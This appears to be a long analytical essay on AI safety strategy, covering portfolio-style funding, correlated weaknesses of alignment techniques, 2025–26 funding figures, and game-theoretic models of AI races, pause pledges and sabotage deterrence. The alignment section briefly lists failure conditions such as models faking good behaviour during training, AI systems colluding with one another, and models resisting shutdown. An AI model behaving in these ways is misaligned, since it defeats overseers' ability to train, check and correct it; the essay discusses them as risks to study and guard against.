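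Diversifying also produces information. Suppose four untested research methods each have a 10% chance, independently, of proving excellent. A funder who commits to one has a 10% chance of backing an excellent method. A funder who pays for a small trial of each, then moves the money to whichever works, has a 34% chance. This is an argument for diversifying early and concentrating later. Manifund, a charitable grants platform that lets selected individuals make grants on their own judgement, gives an example in *Regranting in 2026* (2026). In August 2023, four of these individuals gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that has since merged into an organisation called Resolution and shared in a $160 million grant. But Manifund was raising money when it told this story, and it chose the example because it had worked.

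Finally, people have different skills. A lawyer who can draft an inspection protocol probably can't study the inside of a neural network, so moving everyone to the single best strategy would waste much of what they know.

### Substitutes, components and specialists

How much a portfolio helps depends on how its strategies combine. Some strategies are substitutes, meaning any one of them would be enough. If two methods can each keep an AI system from doing harm, a developer who uses both is safe unless both fail.

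Some strategies are components of one plan, which fails if any of them is missing. A treaty to slow AI development needs governments willing to sign, inspectors able to detect cheating and researchers who use the extra time well. If these have independent chances of 90%, 90% and 10%, the plan has an 8% chance of working. Making the governments certain to sign would raise that only to 9%, but doubling the researchers' chance to 20% would raise it to 16%. Money should go to the weakest component, even though it looks like the least promising investment on its own.

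Michael Dickens found an imbalance of this kind when he reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Technical and policy research reduce risk only if companies and governments adopt the results. Adoption work includes drafting laws, briefing politicians and explaining the risks, and by his quick estimate it received less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites a count, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. If doubling either research or adoption work would multiply the result by the same factor, the two should get equal funding.

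The rest are specialists, like those in the allocation formula, each of which works only in its own world. A portfolio can do acceptably in most worlds even if none of its strategies is robust. The essayist contrasts transparency rules, which are useful in many futures, with verification for a pause treaty, which is vital in some and irrelevant in others. A strategy that helps in fewer futures can still deserve more of the money if it helps enough in them. Suppose doubling the spending on transparency adds one percentage point in 90% of futures, and doubling the spending on verification adds ten points in 15% of them. The average gains are 0.9 and 1.5 points, so if the effects add up, verification should get 62.5% of the money and transparency 37.5%.

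### When everything fails at once

Suppose any one of three approaches would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Now suppose some common cause, such as AI arriving much sooner than expected, has a 30% chance of happening and would defeat all three. Each approach still fails half the time overall, so when the common cause is absent, each must fail with a probability *q* such that 0.3 + 0.7*q* = 0.5. That makes *q* about 0.286. The chance that all three fail is then

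0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286³ ≈ 0.32

Nothing about any single approach has changed, but joint failure is more than two and a half times as likely.

A fourth approach of the same kind would reduce the 32% chance of joint failure by only about one point, to 30.5%, because it does nothing about the common cause. A much worse approach that fails 80% of the time, but independently of the other three, would reduce it to 25%. A funder who ranked projects by their individual chances of success would choose the first, even though the second reduces the chance of joint failure more.

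Correlation has the opposite effect when a strategy needs all of its components. With independent failures, three such components all succeed 12.5% of the time. With the common cause, they all succeed 0.7 × 0.714³, or about 26% of the time, because they tend to fail in the same futures. Advice to make "uncorrelated bets" is therefore good only for strategies that can replace one another, and the planners of a treaty campaign have no reason to look for components that fail in different circumstances.

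### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

AI companies rely on a similar argument when they protect a model with several layers of safety measures, each meant to catch what the others miss. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. The ten would be no better than one if they always failed in the same circumstances.

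To see which case is closer to the truth, they examined seven techniques for training or designing safe AI:

- In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer.
- In learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy the supervisor's mistakes.
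- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI assistants, a stronger model learns from the combined result, and the cycle repeats.
- In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
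- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

They then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. The table follows their discussion, with "possibly" where they are undecided or inconsistent.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, possibly debate |
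| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, possibly iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI and iterated amplification |
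| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The cheap techniques that fit easily into current practice share most of their weaknesses. Every condition that could make human feedback fail could also make AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail, so a company that uses all three has less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost much more. Dung and Mai think that private companies are unlikely to pay for them because they fear falling behind, but that publicly funded projects might.

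They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since bad generalisation is the only condition in the table that threatens both. But they knew of no advanced general-purpose model trained through debate, so it is unclear whether developers could combine the two. Scientist AI might need a new kind of model. But techniques that can't run in the same system can still be useful as reserves. If models started to resist shutdown, a laboratory with another training method ready could switch to it.

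Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it does not estimate correlation. They reasoned from the literature and ran no tests. A shared weakness matters only if the condition that exposes it occurs, and the table gives no probabilities. Two techniques might both break down as AI becomes more capable, but at very different levels of capability, in which case the tougher one would still protect people for a while. Dung and Mai are also inconsistent in places. For example, they call bad generalisation a key weakness of representation engineering but later leave it out. They looked only at training and design, not at methods that limit the damage a badly trained model can do, such as monitoring it. Those methods may provide less correlated protection.

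Nobody seems to have done the same exercise for the broader strategies, but some common causes of failure are easy to name. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, there will be too little time for a treaty, most new laws or a new generation of researchers. Pacing, voluntary audits and much alignment research all depend on the goodwill of a few laboratories. Early automation of AI research could also coincide with uncooperative laboratories, because a company close to winning a race has the least reason to slow down.

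### From different assumptions to uncorrelated bets

AI safety researchers used the word "portfolio" well before the essayist did. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI instead of one strategy for both. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, applied the idea to technical work. She argued that because nobody knew how future AI systems would work, research teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of those assumptions were more likely to be right.

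She listed assumptions about how much future systems would resemble current ones, whether developers should define a goal directly or let the system learn it from people, and whether the system would be a single agent or many separately trained parts. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She defended MIRI's controversial mathematical work because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She also liked the idea of a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check, which would make the results depend less on the judges' tastes.

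The field has since moved towards one end of her range. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions began and spread, finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events it recorded in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%, much of it around a handful of organisations, of which Anthropic is the best connected. Some of this shift was correct by the allocation formula. Worlds in which AI worked quite differently became less likely once language models became the leading approach, so work on those worlds should get a smaller share. Whether that share should be as small as it now is depends on how likely a new kind of AI still is.

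In 2026 one effective altruist argued that as money becomes abundant, missing whole categories of good projects becomes a bigger danger than funding the wrong ones, which was the main danger while money was scarce. He thought funders miss good projects because they favour proposals whose results they can specify in advance. He recommended a spread of weakly correlated bets, including projects with unfamiliar standards of evidence or worldviews, and his suggestions ranged from citizens' assemblies to mindfulness training for researchers. He suggested that funders start with small grants, review them after 6 to 12 months and expand the ones that worked.

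His best example is an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write the principles for an AI model. The resulting model was as capable as one whose principles came from the company's own experts, and it was less biased. That is some evidence that unusual methods can improve a model. It doesn't show that the method would succeed where ordinary alignment fails, which a claim of low correlation requires.

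### Where the money and the people are

The best current figures on AI safety funding come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Many are rough guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
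| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |

These total roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total should come from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grant-maker's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

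The funders are not fully independent of one another. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Manifund, Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. If AI companies lost most of their value, several sources of safety money might shrink at the same time.

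It is much less clear how the money divides between strategies. Manifund also runs Trace, a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety grants since 2003, but warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and that they may be wrong. Funders also may not follow their own plans. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its "Freedom" track to receive $2–4 million in 2026, but its evaluators recommended $31 million, almost half the round. This unplanned division resulted from many separate judgements.

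By one rough count, about 600 full-time staff at organisations in the field worked on technical safety in 2025 and about 500 on everything else, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Fewer than 100 of the 500 were at groups classified as advocacy. The count leaves out many academics and most Chinese groups, and it includes some people who spend only part of their time on AI safety.

The figures support Dickens's claim that few people work on getting research adopted, and they show that one donor's mistakes could affect a large part of the portfolio. Neither set of figures can show whether the field has the right balance, because that would require probabilities for the different worlds and some idea of what an extra person achieves in each.

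### Objections

The logarithmic rule fails when strategies achieve nothing below a minimum size. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, each requiring a different strategy, and each strategy needs $50 million to work at all. Splitting $100 million evenly among the three would leave them all too small to work, while fully funding two would cover two-thirds of the futures. A small community may therefore be right not to prepare for some possible futures, and a growing one should add strategies as it can afford to do them properly.

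The scarcest resource may be people who can judge projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that very few advisers can find and check opportunities. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, has made 1,276 small grants averaging about $7,200. Giving away $30 million at that size would take more than 4,000 grants. Funders can spread money more widely by delegating. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gives around 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants.

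Strategies can also undermine one another. Suppose a treaty campaign alone has a 30% chance of success, and so does an attempt to win the AI race and use the lead carefully. If pursuing both left those chances unchanged and the outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed 51% of the time. But racing makes a treaty offer less believable, and investors may hesitate to fund a race that a treaty could end. If pursuing both cuts the treaty's chance to 10% and the race's to 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, which is lower than the chance of either strategy alone.

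Smaller conflicts occur within a single organisation's work. The foundation Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety research but spends more of its AI money on useful applications and on making AI more capable. Dickens thinks campaigners who stressed how important AI would be have encouraged people to build it. He proposes talking about AI's danger instead of its importance, though a government might conclude that a dangerous technology is also a powerful one.

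Funders have only weak ways of dealing with such conflicts. This year the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process asked nine outside groups for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was disputed. The groups can't veto anything, but polling them may reveal some of the harm that a project's supporters overlook, because some of the people asked would have to bear it.

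The most common abuse of the idea is to defend a weak project as part of a portfolio. Almost any project would help in some imaginable future, and even a project with no chance of success is uncorrelated with the others. In the example of the common cause, adding an independent approach with a 20% chance of success reduced joint failure from 32% to 25%. One with a 1% chance would reduce it by about a third of a percentage point. Low correlation makes a project with a real chance of success more valuable, but it can't make up for the lack of that chance. Someone who proposes an unusual project should be able to name the futures in which it would work, explain why existing projects would fail there, and show that it would not make those projects worse.

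A funder can spread its money across many small grants and still be selective. In 2026, a $1 million round for small projects, run under Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications, at about $30,000 each.

### One person's share

The community can be diversified even if nearly everybody in it specialises, so the arguments for a portfolio don't imply that an individual should pursue several strategies. Someone who divides the week between treaty law, interpretability and hospital security will probably be mediocre at all three, because skill and reputation take years to build.

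People choosing a specialism need to consider what others are doing. As with timelines, the choice depends on Cotton-Barratt's product of odds and leverage. With logarithmic returns, leverage falls as a field becomes more crowded. If the community already divided its effort in proportion to the probabilities, the product would be the same in every field, and each person should do what they are best at. If treaty verification had only a third of its proportional share, one more competent person would add three times as much there as in a field with its full share. An interpretability researcher should then consider moving, unless she is more than three times as good at interpretability as she would be at verification.

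Someone can have good reason to work on a treaty without believing that one is likely, as long as a treaty is possible and too few people are preparing for it. She may spend her career on a plan that she expects to fail, which can be hard to live with. Her judgement may also suffer, because people who work on a strategy for years tend to become convinced by it. A community whose members all overrate their own strategies can still have a good portfolio, but they will struggle to agree on when to drop a strategy.

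Donors also have to consider how other donors will react. If a donor gives $5 million to verification research, and a larger funder responds by moving $4 million it had planned to give to verification into alignment, the donor has in effect added $1 million to verification and $4 million to alignment. Before filling a gap in the portfolio, she should ask the largest funders whether they plan to fill it themselves.

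## Races, incentives and agreements

Donors want much the same result, so they can avoid working at cross purposes by asking one another what they plan to do. Rival companies and governments can't rely on one another's answers. The essayist's fifth belief, that game theory comes first, starts from this problem. A strategy has to give someone in power a reason to adopt it.

That is hard to dispute for a pause treaty or for pacing, where each side may hope that the others will slow down without it. It matters less for resilience, since a country with better-defended hospitals is safer whatever its rivals do. Whether anyone slows down depends on what each side stands to gain or lose and on what it expects the others to do. Game theory doesn't imply that nobody ever will, though some people draw that conclusion.

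### The pause as a game

The table shows illustrative payoffs for one side in a game where two sides can each pause or race. The other side faces the same table.

| This side | Other side pauses | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 7 | 4 |

A side that is sure whether the other will pause or race should do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. If a side that raced while the other paused got 12 instead of 7, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be better whatever the other side did, so both would race and get 4, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both paused.

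In the stag hunt, each side has to judge how likely the other is to pause. If that probability is *p*, pausing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Pausing is better if

10*p* > 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 4/7

A side that sees an even chance of the other pausing should therefore race, even though both would be better off if both paused. If pausing alone were worth 2 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 2/5, and the same side should pause.

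The threshold is *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a side loses by pausing when the other races, and *G* is what it gains by pausing when the other pauses. This has the same form as the formula for when to rely on a fact that might change, which in this case is the other side's restraint.

Insurance against cheating reduces *L*. A country might keep a training run ready to restart, or strengthen its defences against AI-enabled attacks, so that a few months of pausing alone would do it less harm. Verification also reduces *L*, as well as the gain from racing alone. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early, after which the other side resumes racing and both get 4. Racing alone is then worth 5.5 on average, and pausing alone is worth 2.

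| Situation | Pausing alone | Racing alone | Pause if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 7 | 57% |
| With insurance | 2 | 7 | 40% |
| With inspectors | 2 | 5.5 | 31% |
| Bigger prize for racing alone | 0 | 12 | never |
| Bigger prize, with inspectors | 2 | 8 | 50% |

Inspection can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With the bigger prize, any chance of detection above one in four is enough, but just above that level each side would cooperate only if it were almost certain that the other would too.

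Agreement is harder with more players. If one racer can spoil a pause, and each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the probability that all five pause is 59%, just above the 4/7 threshold. With six rivals it falls to 53%, so a company with these payoffs should race, even though it has good reason to trust each rival individually.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Companies also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

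A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival builds one, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a level of safety that no team would want to change on its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

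*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

unless that is more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where *μ* is 1, so dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. It shows the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
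|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more rivals, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of the teams' strengths. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than to know only its own, because a leader with a comfortable margin can be careful and still stay ahead.

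Extra teams occasionally reduce the risk, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. A weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would count in favour of a national project. But their model leaves out what the winner does with its power. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That paper uses the model to study a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits. Such a promise would reduce enmity, because losing the race would be less bad.

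In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a small lead only improves a state's odds of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners. A report that one laboratory was a year ahead might therefore reduce competition, and a report of a tie might increase it.

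States can also bargain over the technology itself. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides gain from keeping the deal, so it needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards for being first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A deal that works when the leader is a year ahead might therefore fail once the other state has nearly caught up.

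### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge raises the risk is weaker evidence against transparency rules than it seems, because the teams in their model each choose once, at the same time, and cannot respond to each other. Two models published in 2026 by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow responses, and in those models secrecy is often the greater danger.

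In the first model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 20% and carries a 10% risk of disaster, the firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit, the firm wants to stop as long as its rival stops too.

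When each of two racing firms can immediately see the other stop, both always stop by a definite point. When that news travels slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. But faster news can also undermine an arrangement to stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first and so may hold out.

Each firm may also suspect that the other would never stop. If they think this likely enough, they race to ruin even if both would have been willing to stop. With moderate trust, they could end up either stopping at once or racing to ruin. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race endlessly.

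The second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to pacing. Firms can change speed at any time and start again after a pause. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Two firms that are level can avoid the danger by slowing to the speed of safety research, but their profits then grow more slowly. For example, if racing would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year and safety research can keep up with half that speed, pacing lowers profit growth by five percentage points, so the firms do better by pacing only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 5%.

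In the model, firms race when risk is low, either racing or pacing can be stable when risk is intermediate, and only pacing can be stable when risk is high. These firms care only about profits, so executives who also want to avoid harming everyone else should be easier to restrain. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This worry is realistic, since METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration included unreleased models.

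The effect of transparency therefore depends on what it reveals. Close rivals may speed up if they learn how strong they are. But if they learn only whether each is keeping to an agreed speed, each can hold back, knowing it will soon hear of any cheating. An auditor could report that a company had exceeded the agreed speed without publishing either company's test scores.

### Racing to win, or racing out of fear

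People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give the winner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style effort to reach AGI first. On this view, the United States should race whatever China does, because winning would be easier if China held back and a Chinese victory would be intolerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses two-by-two tables to show that this view makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is less rewarding than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race.

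Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumption about military advantage but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the project before it was complete. A superintelligence able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, those few people would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race. The race is therefore a stag hunt, in which each side should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects the other to race.

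In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (The printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which doesn't fit their argument.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Even quite unreliable inspections could then be good enough.

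Elsewhere in the paper, they imagine an American government that is about to complete a superintelligence and is 90% sure of controlling it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and that a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of its own. It goes ahead because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. This is a much stricter test than one in nine because it includes only the danger of losing control, whereas the 10 and the 1 also reflect the dangers of war and tyranny. So the trust a treaty needs depends on how dangerous each government thinks winning would be.

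Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge, visible data centres and to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would limit how many other secrets inspectors had to see. That would be true of a secret government project at a remote site, but the most capable systems of 2026 come from companies that sell AI to the public, and METR thought that Anthropic's own use of AI had probably caused most of its acceleration. Inspectors might have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary product development in the same building. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers needed far less computing power or could spread training over many sites.

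Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. By contrast, in the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. In the pause game, the same holds for a side that is certain its rival will race. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect that side's choice.

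A greater danger from racing can persuade a side to pause if it thinks its rival might pause too, but not if it is sure the rival will race. If the expected damage from a race takes 10 off every payoff in the first table except the one for mutual pausing, *L* is still 4, but *G* rises from 3 to 13, and the threshold falls from 57% to 24%.

### The threat of sabotage

Deterrence is meant to change the payoffs without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence could expect them to sabotage its project, which would make racing alone less attractive and pausing alone less dangerous. Hendrycks and his coauthors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers,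 not calling for attacks, and they think careful management could keep it stable.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers readers who want other views to Mazarr, whose proposal relies more on restraint and assurance, and to David Abecassis of MIRI, who has examined what would have to change for the threat to deter. One difficulty is that a government knows when a missile has hit it but may not know when a company's training run has become a bid for dominance. It might therefore attack a harmless project, or wait until sabotage could no longer help.

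Sabotage might also only delay a project. If a cyberattack set a laboratory back three months, both countries would continue the race with more enmity and better-hidden data centres. Enmity raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and hidden progress makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Bombing the data centres would cause a longer delay, but it could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

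A threat of sabotage looks most useful as a backup to an agreement. Negotiators could define violations, inspectors could look for them, and each side would know what to expect if it cheated. Without an agreed definition, each government has to guess what its rival will tolerate.

### Pledges and delays in 2026

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh note that this suggests each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. If both men meant what they said, they have the preferences of players in a stag hunt. But their answers didn't commit them to anything, and an executive who intended to race might say the same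 in the hope that others would slow down.

The next month Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy did not require it to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The condition makes sense in the pause game, because a company that is far ahead can pause and stay in front, while one with rivals close behind would lose its position. But the old pledge had discouraged Anthropic from racing, because breaking a public promise harms a company's reputation. Withdrawing the pledge removed that deterrent and gave rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to pause. It also showed that a promise offers little protection when the company that made it can take it back.

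By June Anthropic had made a new pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. The pledge is still a reasonable move in a stag hunt. It protects Anthropic from pausing alone and assures rivals that they wouldn't be pausing alone either, but it also lets the least willing competitor veto the slowdown.

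Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators embedded in a company, with much the same access as employees, would check how it trains its models and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, and some international coordination would follow.

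Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed to the first step and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Alberto also reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

The pledges on evaluators could change the payoffs. A company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so it loses little if its rivals don't follow. If both companies admit them, each could learn whether the other is keeping its promises, provided the evaluators are free to report what they find. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's November report, and redactions like that could keep OpenAI from learning about a violation and responding to it.

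Other support that autumn was only a statement. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Those tools would improve inspection, but someone would still have to build them.

The White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the end of September, also has no legal force. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. The auditors could eventually make other promises easier to verify, and a company that ignored the accord might be embarrassed. But the accord doesn't penalise companies for racing, so it gives them little reason to slow down.

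Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which could lose the company its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It also reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, but Anthropic did not lose all of that time, because smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of employees had already moved to work such as security and safeguards, and the company began moving more than 100 others.

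Outsiders cannot check the delay directly. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes there was some delay. Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as costly. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

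Anthropic also barred each new frontier model from helping to improve future models for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Game theory would predict this difference. Anthropic can wait briefly on its own, but a long wait would be dangerous unless its competitors waited too. A law would penalize any company that raced, so none would have to trust the others to wait.

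Rivals have so far responded mainly with proposals. On the day of the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had also published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved and proposed using perplexity to measure pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure usually means a better model. A shared measure would make it easier to define cheating, but each company would still be reporting its own results. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

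Amodei's law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and it would not bind Chinese companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China raced anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

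Lifland's plan depends on how much the United States would lose by pausing alone for a short time. If it is a year ahead and two months of restraint would be enough to test China's response, the loss is much smaller than the 0 in the table suggests. If the lead is only six months, and China uses the time to catch up without giving a clear answer, the same test could use up a third of the lead.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, also criticized a domestic speed limit. He wrote that Amodei had not said how to keep the regulators under control, and that the rules would help today's leading AI companies shut out newcomers. Fewer competitors might make the race safer, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a laboratory that would profit from the rules has a reason to exaggerate the safety benefit, so Congress should not rely on its word.

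### What the models leave out

The pause game treats each country as a single player, so a payoff for "the United States" doesn't show who within the country will decide. In September the heads of America's leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down, and the president refused. Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry, such as the hope that AI will find treatments for ageing while they are still alive. Treaty designers have to persuade the people who can block a treaty, and a benefit to their country may not be enough.

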